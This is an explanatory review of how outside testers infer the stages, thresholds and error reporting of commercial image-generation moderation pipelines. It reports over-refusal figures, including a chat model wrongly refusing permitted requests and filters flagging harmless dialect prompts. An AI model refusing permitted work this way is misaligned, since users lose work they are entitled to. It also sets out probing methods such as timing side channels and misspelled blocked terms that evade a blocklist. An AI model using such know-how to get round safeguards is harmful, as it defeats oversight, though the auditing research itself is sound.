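# Inferring the structure of closed image-generation moderation systems from outside: methods, evidence and limits

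## How image-moderation pipelines are arranged and what an outside tester can see

A text-to-image service uses a machine-learning model to make a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Between the request and the picture, commercial services run a moderation pipeline, a sequence of safety stages that can each block the request, change it or let it pass. Developers publish only an outline of these stages, and users see only the final image or refusal, so researchers have to infer the stages from these results. Their basic method is black-box testing, in which they send requests and observe responses without access to the service's code, its logs or the model's weights (the numbers the model learned in training).

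Most of the detailed work concerns DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, two OpenAI systems that no longer run. *Create image*, the reference page for OpenAI's image interface, gives 12 May 2026 as the retirement date of both and directs programmers to the newer GPT Image models. The general arrangement has survived, however, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) still lists checks before generation, on the inputs and on the finished image.

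Security researchers test these systems to learn whether the safeguards hold. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) studied DALL·E because OpenAI had not documented the design of its filters, and argued that such secrecy keeps outsiders from giving useful feedback. Bias auditors test whether a filter treats people unequally. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) compared prompts in Standard American English with the same prompts in five other varieties of English. Rights holders have reason to check whether a service will draw their characters, and journalists have reason to check whether a company's product follows its published rules. Paying customers also test, usually out of irritation. In *API Issue*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complained that the API refused image requests that ChatGPT carried out.

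### One request, stage by stage

OpenAI's *Image generation*, a guide for programmers, uses the harmless example of a grey tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The pipeline described below is a composite, and real services omit, duplicate or reorder its stages.

A request may first go to a chat model, the language model that holds the conversation. This model processes the whole exchange, including earlier messages, and follows both the developer's written instructions and habits from its training. It can refuse in ordinary prose, in which case the image generator never runs. If it accepts the request, it calls the generator as a tool. Programmers can also bypass the chat model. OpenAI offers one interface in which a chat model calls the image tool and another that sends requests directly to the image model. A tester who uses both may be testing two different pipelines under the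 same brand name.

A text filter then checks the prompt before any image exists. The simplest kind is a blocklist, a list of words or names that cause a prompt to be rejected. Blocklists run quickly and take little compute, but they ignore context. If a developer put the word "shot" on one, a request for a shot of espresso would fail. A classifier is more flexible. Developers train it on labelled examples to score new text. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes one that the company offers as a separate product, which returns a yes-or-no flag, a set of categories and a score for each category. Neither the cat nor the otter should trigger either kind of filter, so the prompt passes.

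In prompt rewriting, a language model replaces the user's text with a revised prompt, and the generator works from that. This step blocks nothing by itself. In an example that OpenAI prints, the user's wording left it unclear which of two animals had the scarf. In the revised prompt, the otter wears it, both animals are friendly, and the style is heartwarming. These changes are meant to improve the picture, but rewriting can also be used for safety. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, which covers the version of DALL·E 3 that Microsoft hosted until March 2026, the rewriting step included guidance meant to reduce requests for copyrighted characters, public figures, and sexual or violent content. The same step turned a request for a watercolour of the Seattle skyline into a paragraph with a sunset, the Space Needle and Mount Rainier. The same prompt could produce different revised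 prompts on different runs.

Prompt rewriting affects what a tester can infer, because every later stage checks text that the user did not write. It also shows that the order of stages can vary. Microsoft described rewriting as coming before the content filter, and Villa and colleagues likewise placed DALL·E 3's main text filter after rewriting.

Before the generator can draw anything, a component called the text encoder converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings receive lists that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity. For two embeddings *a* and *b* it is

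cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

the product of the two lists, entry by entry and summed, divided by their lengths. The value is 1 when both point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An embedding check compares the prompt with stored embeddings of forbidden concepts and blocks the request if any similarity is too high. It can catch a paraphrase that contains no listed word. The cat and the otter should lie far from all such concepts.

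An embedding stage can also alter a request without the user's knowledge. *InGuard* (2026) describes a system for open-weight generators, models whose parameters anyone can download. The system grades each prompt on its embedding, changes the embeddings of risky prompts and then inspects an estimate of the image during generation. A user whose prompt embedding had been changed would simply receive an image, possibly a tamer one than expected.

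The image generator also affects what a tester sees, although it is not strictly a safety stage. OpenAI reports using safety classifiers to keep explicit and other harmful material out of the training data. A generator that has learned little about a subject draws it badly or leaves it out, and to an outside tester this looks much like the result of a stage that edits requests.

Last, an image filter scores the finished picture. When a user uploads a photograph for editing, a similar filter can check it before generation. Some filters use only the picture, while others, as Villa and colleagues note, also use the prompt. The decision rule can combine several scores. For example, Kim and colleagues labelled images with a classifier that scores sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content separately, and they counted an image as toxic if any score exceeded 0.5. The otter picture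 passes and the user receives it. If the filter had blocked it, the service would already have used the computing time needed to generate it.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The 0.5 in that rule is the threshold above which a classifier's score leads to a block. Small changes in a prompt can move its score past the threshold. Kim and colleagues give the example of a description of a black-and-white photograph showing an open laptop on an unmade bed. A widely used open-source text classifier, which they call NSFW-T, also has a threshold of 0.5. It scored the description 0.07 in Standard American English and 0.69 in African American Vernacular English.

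Blocking that second description would be a false positive, the rejection of something harmless. A false negative is a harmful prompt that gets through. To measure both, a researcher needs prompts already labeled harmful or harmless. Kim and colleagues ran three text filters on 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts in Standard American English. The counts below are calculated from the rates they report.

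| Filter | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T | 1,587 (71.62%) | 629 | 374 (15.58%) |
| LatentGuard | 826 (37.27%) | 1,390 | 91 (3.79%) |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 665 (30.01%) | 1,551 | 5 (0.21%) |

Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful prompts but also flags more harmless ones, and the developer has to choose a balance between the two. The differences between rows have other causes as well. The harmful prompts came from a benchmark with 14 categories of risk, and a filter's developer may never have meant to cover all of them, so a miss in this table is a miss by the benchmark's standard, not necessarily the developer's. Over-refusal means refusing a request that the developer's own policy allows, so a tester has to know the policy as well as the prompt to establish it.

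Error rates also depend on a prompt's dialect. When Kim and colleagues had a language model rewrite the harmless prompts in Chicano English, NSFW-T flagged 43.75 per cent of them, nearly three times the rate for Standard American English. Rewriting them in Indian English hardly changed the rate. A filter's false-positive rate therefore depends on the set of prompts used to measure it.

### What a tester can set and what comes back

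A tester of a closed service never sees the scores behind such decisions. The tester can only vary some conditions and record the results.

Testers have the most choice in a prompt's wording and language. Villa and colleagues built 3,402 test prompts for DALL·E by combining 42 base prompts with three prefixes and 27 languages, so an analyst can change the language while keeping the content the same. Testers can also change some settings. OpenAI lets programmers choose between standard and less restrictive filtering, and Black Forest Labs, another developer of image generators, offers an adjustable safety tolerance. Google Cloud lets Imagen users turn off prompt rewriting, which is close to removing one stage of the pipeline and observing the rest.

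Testers need to repeat prompts because the moderation stages can be random. Villa and colleagues saw DALL·E 3 refuse a prompt and then accept the same prompt on a later attempt, and also the reverse. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence about a prompt, and the natural measure is the refusal rate over many attempts. Testers also choose when to send requests. Timing affects measurements of delay because a busy server is slower regardless of moderation, and it affects comparisons over months because developers change their systems.

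Testers can easily overlook moderation at the account level. Applications built on OpenAI's interface can attach a stable identifier for each end user, which OpenAI uses for safety monitoring and abuse detection, and the company suspends some accounts when it detects continuing misuse. A long run of provocative test prompts can therefore lead to a suspension that ends the experiment, and a tester cannot assume that the service treats each request in isolation.

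A returned image shows that every blocking stage let the request through, although those stages may have changed it. A refusal may arrive as prose or as an error code, and this difference can help a tester work out which part of the system refused. On Google Cloud, a refusal by the model itself usually comes as a text answer with the status of a normally completed response, while the safety filters return separate signals for a blocked prompt and a blocked image. A script that counted only error codes would miss the model's own refusals. Billing can also help show where a request was stopped. Black Forest Labs' *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* (2026) states that customers pay nothing for a request that the company's moderation system stops at the input.

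Some services also return the revised prompt, though not through every interface. OpenAI returns it when a chat model calls the image tool but, according to its reference page, not when a request goes directly to the GPT Image models. A tester can also measure the delay, because a request that fails before generation should fail sooner than one that fails after it. But delay has many causes. OpenAI warns that complex prompts may take up to two minutes and that a higher setting for planning the image can add to the wait.

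Outside testers can sometimes see internal data that a service exposes unintentionally. Villa and colleagues recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers sent to their browser and found the revised prompt, which arrived in pieces and never appeared on the page. The same traffic contained the errors from DALL·E 3 and allowed them to time the prompt rewriting separately from the image generation. This is grey-box testing, which is black-box testing aided by some internal information that the service exposes. The researchers reported the leak, and OpenAI's security team acknowledged it.

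OpenAI now documents an optional field in its error messages that attributes a block to the input, the output or, rarely, an unknown stage. Developers can therefore get some of the information that required packet capture in the DALL·E study, but the internal labels and scores remain hidden.

### The passing formula

For a chain of blocking stages, the chance that a request ends in an image is the product of the chances of passing each stage, given that the request has passed all the earlier ones. With three stages:

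P(image) = P(pass 1) × P(pass 2 | passed 1) × P(pass 3 | passed 1 and 2)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a tester sends 1,000 prompts, one image each, to a hypothetical service with a text filter, an embedding check and an image filter. The text filter passes 900 prompts, or 0.90. The embedding check passes 855 of those 900, or 0.95. The generator makes 855 images and the image filter passes 684 of them, or 0.80. The product 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 is 0.684, so the overall refusal rate is 31.6 per cent.

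The conditions in the formula are easy to drop, but they matter because different stages tend to block the same prompts. If the developer turned off the text filter and the embedding check, all 1,000 prompts would produce images, and the image filter might then block 250 of them. These would be the 171 it already blocks plus 79 of the 145 prompts that the two text-side stages normally stop. Measured alone, the image filter would pass 75 per cent. Using that figure in the formula would give about 641 images, 43 fewer than the service delivers.

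A tester who sees only an image or a uniform refusal counts 684 successes and 316 refusals, the same totals that a single filter with a pass rate of 68.4 per cent would produce. If the error messages distinguish input blocks from output blocks, the tester counts 145 at the input and 171 at the output, and can calculate pass rates of 0.80 for the image filter and 0.855 for everything before it. However many requests the tester sends, these counts cannot show that two stages produced the 0.855, or that their separate pass rates were 0.90 and 0.95.

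A rewriting stage that never refuses contributes a factor of 1, but it still changes the result because the later factors depend on the rewritten text.

The measured pass rate also depends on whether a tester counts images or requests. OpenAI's interface accepts requests for up to ten images, and the programmer in *API Issue* reports that it can return fewer than requested without explaining why. Suppose each of six images has a 0.80 chance of passing the image filter, independently of the others (a generous assumption for images from one prompt). All six pass about 26 per cent of the time, and at least one passes more than 99.99 per cent of the time. A tester who counted any returned image as a success would conclude that the filter blocks almost nothing, when it actually blocks one image in five.

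### Five conclusions, from easier to harder

A tester's most basic goal is to establish that a moderation stage exists. If one prompt repeatedly fails while a close variant succeeds, and ordinary faults such as rate limits do not explain the difference, something in the service is blocking requests by content. Stages that alter requests are harder to detect because they produce no refusal. To find them, the tester needs the revised prompt or a careful comparison of images.

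The tester also needs evidence about order to determine where the stage sits in the pipeline. An error that names the input or the output shows roughly where it is. If the error names neither, the delay can help, as can a revised prompt, which shows that the request reached at least the rewriting step.

Outside tests give much weaker evidence of how a stage works than of where it sits in the pipeline. If every sentence containing a certain word fails, that suggests a blocklist, but a classifier that gives the word great weight could produce the same results on those sentences. Villa and colleagues held that their evidence supported the relative positions of the filters in DALL·E, but they offered their accounts of how each filter works only as suggestions, drawn partly from earlier literature and OpenAI's documents.

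Coverage means the range of subjects, languages and phrasings that a stage blocks. No tester can try them all, since OpenAI's interface alone accepts prompts of up to 32,000 characters, so any claim about coverage is an extrapolation from a sample. Kim and colleagues found that NSFW-T's false-positive rate rose by 0.12 percentage points for harmless prompts in Indian English and by 28.17 points for those in Chicano English. An auditor who had tested only Indian English might have concluded that the filter was fair to dialect speakers.

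The threshold is usually the hardest part to find, because a tester learns only which side of it a request fell on. In the earlier example, one description of the unmade bed scored 0.07 and was accepted, while the other scored 0.69 and was blocked. A tester could infer that the threshold lies between those scores, and could use more prompts with scores in the gap to narrow the range towards the true value of 0.5. This works only because NSFW-T is public, so anyone can compute its scores. The scores also do not carry over to other filters. LatentGuard, for example, compares embeddings and has a default threshold of 9.0131 on its own scale. For a hidden classifier, the tester has neither the scores nor the scale, and can at best collect prompts that fall just on either side of the threshold.

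This ranking assumes a service that discloses almost nothing. However, according to Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings*, Imagen users can request rounded safety scores for both the input and the output. A tester with these scores may be able to bracket a threshold in an afternoon but still not know what the filter covers.

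## What developers' documents and error codes disclose

A developer can switch off one stage of its own pipeline, run the same prompts again and count the difference. Outside testers cannot do this, but OpenAI has published some such counts in its system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, tests and safeguards. Developers also disclose something about each blocked request in the error messages their services return to programmers.

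### What one extra stage gained and cost

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) covers 4o image generation, the successor to DALL·E 3. The pipeline could block a request at three points. The chat model could refuse to call the image tool. If it called the tool, text and image classifiers could block the prompt before generation. After generation, classifiers for child sexual abuse material and a reasoning model trained on OpenAI's content policy could block the picture. OpenAI's web page for the addendum has only the date and the introduction, but rivista.ai hosts the full text with the tables.

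OpenAI hired outside testers to provoke failures by hand, a practice known as red teaming, and turned thousands of their conversations into an automatic test. It scored the pipeline with and without the chat model's refusals on this test, on synthetic conversations, and on text prompts meant to reflect real use. A "not unsafe" score of 1 would mean that no output broke the policy, and a "not over-refused" score of 1 would mean that the system refused no permitted request.

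| Test set | Not unsafe, prompt and output blocking only | Not unsafe, chat-model refusals added | Not over-refused, prompt and output blocking only | Not over-refused, chat-model refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual red teaming | 0.955 | 0.971 | 0.941 | 0.856 |
| Automated red teaming | 0.969 | 0.975 | 0.899 | 0.830 |
| Real-world scenarios | 0.929 | 0.932 | 0.996 | 0.993 |

On the manual red-teaming set, the chat model cut unsafe results from 4.5 to 2.9 per cent and raised over-refusal from 5.9 to 14.4 per cent. OpenAI does not state whether both percentages are shares of all conversations. If they are, there were 16 fewer unsafe results and 85 more wrongful refusals per 1,000 conversations. If the over-refusal score covers only permitted requests, the number of added wrongful refusals per unsafe result prevented depends on how many permitted requests the test contained.

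Over-refusal rose much less on the real-world prompts, from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent. Red teamers look for the edges of a policy, so their conversations probably contain many borderline requests, many of which a cautious chat model would refuse. However, the unsafe rate on the real-world prompts is about 7 per cent, higher than on either adversarial set. OpenAI calls these prompts representative of production, but it probably drew them from requests that already touched on a safety category, since it is hard to believe that one ordinary request in 14 ended in a forbidden image.

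The comparison also measures only part of the chat model's effect. By the passing formula, about 64 per cent of the unsafe results that got past the other filters also got past the chat model (0.029 divided by 0.045). The chat model may have refused many more harmful requests that the later filters would have blocked anyway, which the comparison does not count.

Most of the change came from the policies on violent, abusive or hateful imagery. On the 1,266 examples of this kind in the manual set, the chat model lowered the unsafe rate from 8.6 to 4.8 per cent and raised over-refusal from 8.3 to 20.5 per cent. On the 364 examples of erotic content, over-refusal rose from 8.8 to 11.6 per cent. Nothing changed for instructions for illicit activities, but that category has only 25 examples. Its "not unsafe" score is 0.999, which no whole number of examples out of 25 can give, so the scores must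 be averages or weighted figures of some kind that OpenAI does not describe.

An outside tester can approximate this experiment by sending the same prompts through a chat model and directly to the image model. The direct route skips prompt rewriting as well as the chat model's refusals, so any difference in results may come from either or both.

The addendum also gives the measured error rates of a single classifier, which is a rarer kind of disclosure. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to photorealistic pictures of children, so it built the classifier to sort uploaded photographs into those with no photorealistic person, those with an adult and those with a child. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier found 97 per cent of the 1,113 pictures of children. Only 80 per cent of its "child" labels were correct, which implies about 270 mistaken labels. OpenAI chose this balance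 deliberately and warned that the classifier might flag younger-looking adults. This warning offers a documented explanation if the service refuses to edit photographs of young adults, which black-box results alone could hardly supply.

### How much two layers overlap

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, dated 21 April, is the most informative of the three cards about how stages interact. OpenAI wrote prompts designed to elicit forbidden images and had an automatic grader judge each picture ten times, taking the consensus. For every picture judged to violate the policy, OpenAI then checked separately whether the layer that reviews prompts would have caught the request and whether the layer that reviews images would have caught the result. It ran these tests in the model's standard mode, called instant, and in a thinking mode that reasons and uses tools before drawing.

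OpenAI gives the totals for each layer and the number that only the prompt layer caught. The other overlaps follow by subtraction.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images judged to violate policy | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by both layers | 469 | 173 |
| Caught by the image layer only | 129 | 184 |
| Caught by the prompt layer only | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |

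A live service that stops each request at the first block and labels the block as input or output would make the image layer look weaker than it is. In instant mode, the 529 requests that the prompt layer catches would all appear as input blocks, and only 129 pictures would appear as output blocks, although the image layer recognised 598 of the 685, or 87.3 per cent. Its catch rate would also look lower, at 82.7 per cent, because it would check only the 156 violating requests that got past the prompt layer. Error labels show which stage acted first, so a late stage can be much stronger than its share of the blocks suggests.

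Readers can also use the counts to check whether the two layers fail independently. If they did, about 20 of the 685 violating images in instant mode would have escaped both layers. In fact 27 did, so the layers have some tendency to miss the same images. In thinking mode, independence predicts about 56 misses, and there were 58. Multiplying the separate miss rates would have been a fair approximation there, but confirming that requires the joint counts.

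Thinking mode produced far fewer violating images than instant mode, 6.7 per cent against 22.0 per cent. OpenAI attributes this to training that teaches the model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. The two layers caught a smaller share of the violating images in thinking mode, 87.5 per cent against 96.1 per cent, perhaps because the training had already removed the obvious cases. As a result, the share of all generated images that were violating and undetected was nearly the same, 0.87 per cent in instant mode and 0.84 per cent in thinking mode. From outside, though, the modes could look quite different, since instant mode often blocks while thinking mode often returns a picture that differs from the request. A low refusal rate in thinking mode would therefore be poor evidence of weak moderation.

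All of this depends on OpenAI's own grader, and any picture it wrongly passed is missing from the 685. The April card also has no counterpart to the over-refusal scores of March 2025, because OpenAI used only prompts meant to produce violations. Its figures therefore measure what the layers catch, but not how often they block ordinary users' acceptable requests.

### The September 2026 card and its outcomes

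OpenAI describes several safeguards, in order, for ChatGPT Images 2.5, which it released in two versions named Sunburst and Flare. Checks based on a large language model examine a request before it reaches the image system, and OpenAI calls blocks at this stage upstream refusals. Inside the image system, a reasoning model monitors all the text and images supplied to the generator and can stop the request (input blocking). It then inspects the finished picture and can block it (output blocking). The reasoning model also applies a separate policy on biological risk to both inputs and outputs.

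In a later offline review, automated systems and human reviewers check conversations for biological misuse, using the monitor's findings as one signal. This can lead to the kind of account suspension described earlier. Individual refusals don't reveal the review, so a tester would notice it only when an account stopped working, and even then might not know which requests had caused the suspension.

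OpenAI tested the whole system with another set of adversarial prompts. The results for Sunburst, in selected categories, were:

| Category | Safe image | Blocked | Unsafe image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Violence or gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Nonviolent and violent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

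Over all the prompts, a request for a forbidden picture usually produced a harmless one, but in the sexual-content row it usually produced no picture. A researcher who measured strictness by refusal rate would rate the service nearly ten times stricter on sexual content than on political content, although the shares of unsafe images that reached the user were almost the same.

In the middle column, OpenAI also combines upstream, input and output blocks into one figure, so the September card gives no pass rate for any single stage. The column also can't show how many of the blocked requests would have led to an unsafe image, because requests stopped before generation never produced an image to check. OpenAI labels them all as blocked unsafe generations, which assumes that every one would have been unsafe.

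Sample sizes are also missing, though some can be inferred from the percentages. Those for sexual content, across the three models that OpenAI compared, fit a set of 193 prompts. For Sunburst that would be 20 safe pictures, 172 blocks and one unsafe picture shown. In the extremism category, the unsafe rate fell from 2.56 per cent for Images 2.0 to zero for Sunburst, which fits a set of 39 prompts with one failure for Images 2.0 and none for Sunburst. OpenAI applied a McNemar test, which compares two systems on the same items using only those where they disagree. It itself reported that no difference in unsafe images shown was statistically significant, including the overall fall from 1.64 per cent for Images 2.0 to 1.09 per cent for Sunburst.

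That 1.64 per cent, from September, is nearly double the April rate for the same product, when OpenAI's numbers implied that 0.87 per cent of images in instant mode violated policy and went undetected. The prompts and grading differed, and the safeguards may have changed, so the comparison does not establish that the safeguards became less effective. A single percentage from a system card means little without its test set. OpenAI warns that neither set of rates represents everyday traffic.

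### From "safety classifiers" to "policy checks"

Successive cards can also provide evidence of drift, the change in a deployed system over time. In April, OpenAI wrote that "safety classifiers" evaluated requests before they reached the image model. In September, it wrote that "LLM-based policy checks" did this. Its summary of the pipeline also changed, from special-purpose text classifiers to special-purpose safety prompts, presumably meaning written instructions to a language model. The September summary adds a combined analysis of an uploaded image and its prompt to detect malicious edits. Most of the surrounding text is identical, so the changes look deliberate.

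But OpenAI does not say that it replaced one component with another, and it describes the new system as built on the same foundations as the old one. A language model that reads a policy and returns a verdict is also a classifier in the broad sense, so OpenAI may have changed the software between 21 April and 8 September, or it may have described the same software more precisely. Refusal records from before and after that period would help only a little, because a new image generator arrived at the same time and could alone have changed the results.

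In March 2025, OpenAI described classifiers that checked the image tool's inputs and a reasoning model that checked its output. By April 2026, the reasoning model checked both. An account of the input filter that was accurate in 2025 may therefore be outdated.

Policies change as well as mechanisms, and outside tests can easily confuse the two. With its DALL·E models, OpenAI had tried to prevent any image of a public figure. When it launched 4o image generation, it dropped that rule for adults, let public figures opt out, and added a refusal for pictures in the style of a living artist. If a tester had sent the same politicians' names to both systems and seen fewer refusals from the newer one, that would not show that the filter had become less accurate. Newer models can also refuse more. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Gpt-image-1 Moderation Blocks Prompts Allowed by DALL·E 3 (Pop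 Culture References)*, a programmer complained that a newer model rejected film characters that DALL·E 3 had drawn. Without a published rule on this, he could not tell whether the cause was a new policy or a mistake.

System cards go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* index page already lists a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6, so the September description is no longer the newest. OpenAI has also shut down every GPT Image model older than GPT Image 2, so outsiders can no longer check the 2025 figures on the models that produced them.

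### Google's support codes and safety scores

Google gives outsiders much more detail about each blocked request. Google Cloud's *Responsible AI and usage guidelines for Imagen* explains the support codes that can accompany a refusal by Imagen, one of Google's image generators. Each eight-digit code stands for a category of harm and usually a stage in the pipeline. For example, 61493863 means a filter found violence in the prompt, and 56562880 means a filter found it in the generated image. The page lists 25 codes in 14 categories.

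With these codes, a tester can sort refusals by stage and category without measuring delays. Codes for dangerous content, personal information, toxic language and vulgar language exist only for prompts, while the code for a forbidden face or person exists only for images. Three categories, including sexual content, have two output codes each. This could mean that two filters check for the same kind of content or that one filter applies two rules, but Google does not explain which.

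Some codes are less specific. One covers "celebrity or child" in both prompts and images, so it doesn't distinguish a celebrity from a child or a blocked prompt from a blocked image. Three codes fall under the catch-all category "Other".

The accompanying message can also mislead, because its wording is not good evidence that Imagen matches prompts against a blocklist. When Imagen rejects a prompt, the standard message is that the prompt "contains sensitive words". The examples use this sentence as a general explanation, and in one of them the attached code belongs to the miscellaneous category. Google probably wrote the message this way for customers' convenience.

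Imagen's optional safety scores can help set a lower limit on a filter's threshold. They rate attributes such as violence, weapons and politics to one decimal place. If the filter uses the violence score, an accepted picture that scores 0.4 shows that the threshold lies above roughly 0.35. Blocked pictures cannot supply an upper limit in the same way, because Google Cloud provides scores only for unfiltered inputs and outputs.

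Google states that the published attributes and the actual filters do not correspond one to one. For instance, it gives a score for health but does not block anything because of it, and it withholds the scores of some sensitive internal filters. Someone could therefore chart hundreds of scores for an attribute that does not affect what gets blocked.

The adjustable settings partly make up for the missing scores. Imagen offers three levels of filtering for generated images, and the middle one is the default. Suppose a tester generates many images from the same prompts at two of these levels. If the accepted images have violence scores up to 0.7 at the lenient level but only up to 0.4 at the strict level, the filter probably uses the violence score or something closely related to it, and the two maxima give approximate cut-offs. If the scores have the same range at both levels, the filter may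 not use violence, or the prompts may not have come near either threshold. Images vary from run to run, so a few at each level would not be enough.

A separate setting controls whether generated images may include people. It can allow everyone, allow adults only or exclude people and faces altogether, and its default depends on the model. Two Imagen versions tested at their defaults might therefore refuse requests for pictures of children at different rates because of this setting rather than their classifiers. Testers can avoid this confusion by setting the option explicitly and recording the value.

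Google Cloud publishes almost the same list of codes for its Gemini image models, a separate family from Imagen, but omits the category for third-party content (material belonging to other rights holders). The omission might reflect a difference between the pipelines or, just as plausibly, an outdated page.

### Error messages from OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's image interface uses the code "moderation_blocked" for a moderation failure. According to OpenAI's documentation, the optional details can include the input or output label described earlier and broad categories such as harassment, self-harm, sexual content or violence. The input label covers everything supplied with a request. The documentation lists no separate label for an upstream refusal, so a tester could not use this field to tell whether the language-model check or the later input monitor blocked a request.

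Developers may also withhold this information from users. OpenAI advises them to show users a generic message and keep the details for their own logs. Someone testing a third-party application built on OpenAI's service may therefore see the same refusal each time, even though the application's developer received a stage and a category with it.

Posts on OpenAI's developer forum contain errors with much less information. One user, in *DALL-E API*, quoted an error from the older models that had an empty message and code and identified the problem only as a user error. The poster called it obvious that OpenAI had begun applying the moderation from GPT Image 1, a later model, to DALL·E, but an error with no code cannot support that conclusion. In the complaint about film characters, the error had the moderation code but neither a stage nor a category. A third post, *Moderation cannot be appealed,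 is this an OpenAI trick?*, includes an error that names a category of violation in the message text, again without a stage. These examples show that errors from one company's image models have carried very different amounts of information, but they are users' undated copies, so they do not establish when OpenAI added each field.

OpenAI offers its separate moderation classifier free of charge, so a researcher can run a refused prompt through it. OpenAI's image documentation gives no basis for treating the resulting score as the one that caused the refusal. At best, a high score supports a guess about which subject triggered the block.

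For Microsoft's Azure, which hosts OpenAI's models for business customers, the evidence on error messages is second-hand. Singh (2025), in *DALL·E (gpt-image-1) Prompt Rejected by Content Safety Filter*, asked on Microsoft's support forum about a blocked picture of a child with a puppy. A volunteer moderator, Sina Salam, replied that blocked prompts and blocked images produce the same error code with different messages. If he is right, a script that records only the code cannot distinguish a blocked prompt from a blocked image. Salam was not writing on Microsoft's behalf, and researchers should check his account against live responses before basing a measurement on it.

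The comparison below combines the documentation with these users' reports.

| Service | Stage revealed | Category revealed | Score revealed | Setting adjustable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT Image models | Input, output or unknown, in an optional field | Broad labels, in the same field | No | Standard or less restrictive filtering |
| OpenAI, DALL·E models (retired) | Not in the error that a forum user posted | Not in that error | Not in that error | None, according to the same user |
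| Google, Imagen | Input or output, by most support codes | Yes, 14 categories | Rounded, for unfiltered content only | Three filter levels and three settings for people |
| Google, Gemini image models | Model refusal, blocked prompt or blocked image | Yes, 13 categories | None listed | Google mentions configurable filters |
| Microsoft Azure | Prompt or image, by the message text, according to Salam | Not in the prompt error that Salam quotes | Not in that error | One blocked capability available on request |

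For Black Forest Labs, the nearest equivalents are the adjustable safety tolerance and the billing rule described earlier.

The tester does not always have sole control over the settings in the last column. Microsoft's instructions for Azure's image models describe a capability that is blocked by default. Customers can request it, and those on the enterprise tier receive it automatically. OpenAI applies stricter safeguards to users it believes are under 18. Two people can therefore send the same prompt to the same model on the same day and correctly report different results.

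### When the documentation is wrong or incomplete

Developers know their own pipelines, so their descriptions are more reliable than most outside tests for establishing which stages exist and in what rough order. But developers also choose what to publish. OpenAI released over-refusal figures in March 2025 and left them out of both 2026 cards discussed here. It released joint counts for two layers in April, but only combined outcomes in September. Outsiders cannot repeat any of these evaluations exactly because the cards do not include the prompts.

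Google Cloud's documentation for Imagen is inconsistent even on plain technical facts. Imagen has an option that makes the service explain why it filtered a picture. According to the page on safety settings, this option is on by default. According to the usage guidelines, it is off by default, and filtered pictures are missing from the response unless the programmer turns it on. This matters to anyone counting refusals, because with the option off, a request for four images could return two with no sign of what happened to the others. The page on safety settings also names two different versions of one Imagen model in its lists of defaults for pictures of people.

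A tester can resolve such a conflict by setting the option explicitly, or by leaving it out and checking the response. Live responses also reveal cases that the documentation would not lead a programmer to expect, such as the unlabelled refusals that testers have received from Google's Nano Banana image models. OpenAI promises only that an error "may" include the moderation details. A missing field therefore does not show which stage blocked the request, and it needs its own column in the data. Dropping those refusals from the count, or assigning them to the input stage because most labelled blocks came from there, would make the estimated pass rates for both stages wrong by an unknown amount.

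## What response times reveal

When a refusal doesn't identify the filter that produced it, a tester can still measure how long it took to arrive. If the stages run one after another, a text filter's refusal should arrive sooner than an image filter's, because the image filter can't run until the picture has been generated. Security researchers call a response time that leaks information about hidden processing a timing side channel.

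For text models with external filters, *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) gives the total delay as a sum:

L = T_pf + T_llm + T_rf + 2T_net

Total response time is the sum of the times taken by the prompt filter, the language model and the response filter, plus the network time to reach each filter. In an image service, an image generator replaces the language model, and prompt rewriting adds more time. The response time for a refusal includes only the steps up to and including the stage that caused it.

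Suppose rewriting takes 3 seconds, the text filter 0.2, the generator 8, the image filter 0.5 and the network 0.1 in total. If the text filter runs before rewriting, its refusals arrive after 0.3 seconds. If it runs after rewriting, they arrive after 3.3 seconds. The image filter's refusals and accepted images both arrive after 11.8 seconds, because both have been through every stage.

Real response times are longer and less regular, because networks and busy servers add delays. Since these delays can only lengthen the wait, the fastest of many refusals is often a better guide to the processing time than the average. The method also works only if there are filters both before and after a slow step. Villa and colleagues mention a security competition for language models in which every filter ran after the model finished its output, so response times did not help the contestants.

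### Fast and slow refusals in DALL·E 2

In their first timing experiment, Villa and colleagues looked for a blocklist in DALL·E 2. They took 25 terms, including the names of political leaders and words from earlier research on the filter in Stable Diffusion, an open-weight generator. They confirmed that DALL·E 2 refused all of the terms, then misspelled each one by changing at least one letter. To reduce the effect of brief changes in server load, they alternated between the two spellings, repeated the requests and took the median response time for each spelling.

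DALL·E 2 refused every original term within 0.25 seconds. It also refused every altered version, but always more slowly and with more varied response times. A blocklist that matches exact spellings would explain the fast refusals. The altered terms would pass the blocklist and then fail a slower check.

The slower check almost certainly came before image generation too. The researchers' charts show median refusal times within about two seconds for all the altered terms, while successful DALL·E 2 images took roughly ten seconds or more. Villa and colleagues suggest that this check compared embeddings made with CLIP, an OpenAI model that represents texts and images in the same set of coordinates. Computing an embedding takes longer than looking up a word and is more sensitive to server load, which would fit the wider spread in refusal times. An ordinary text classifier would also fit that spread.

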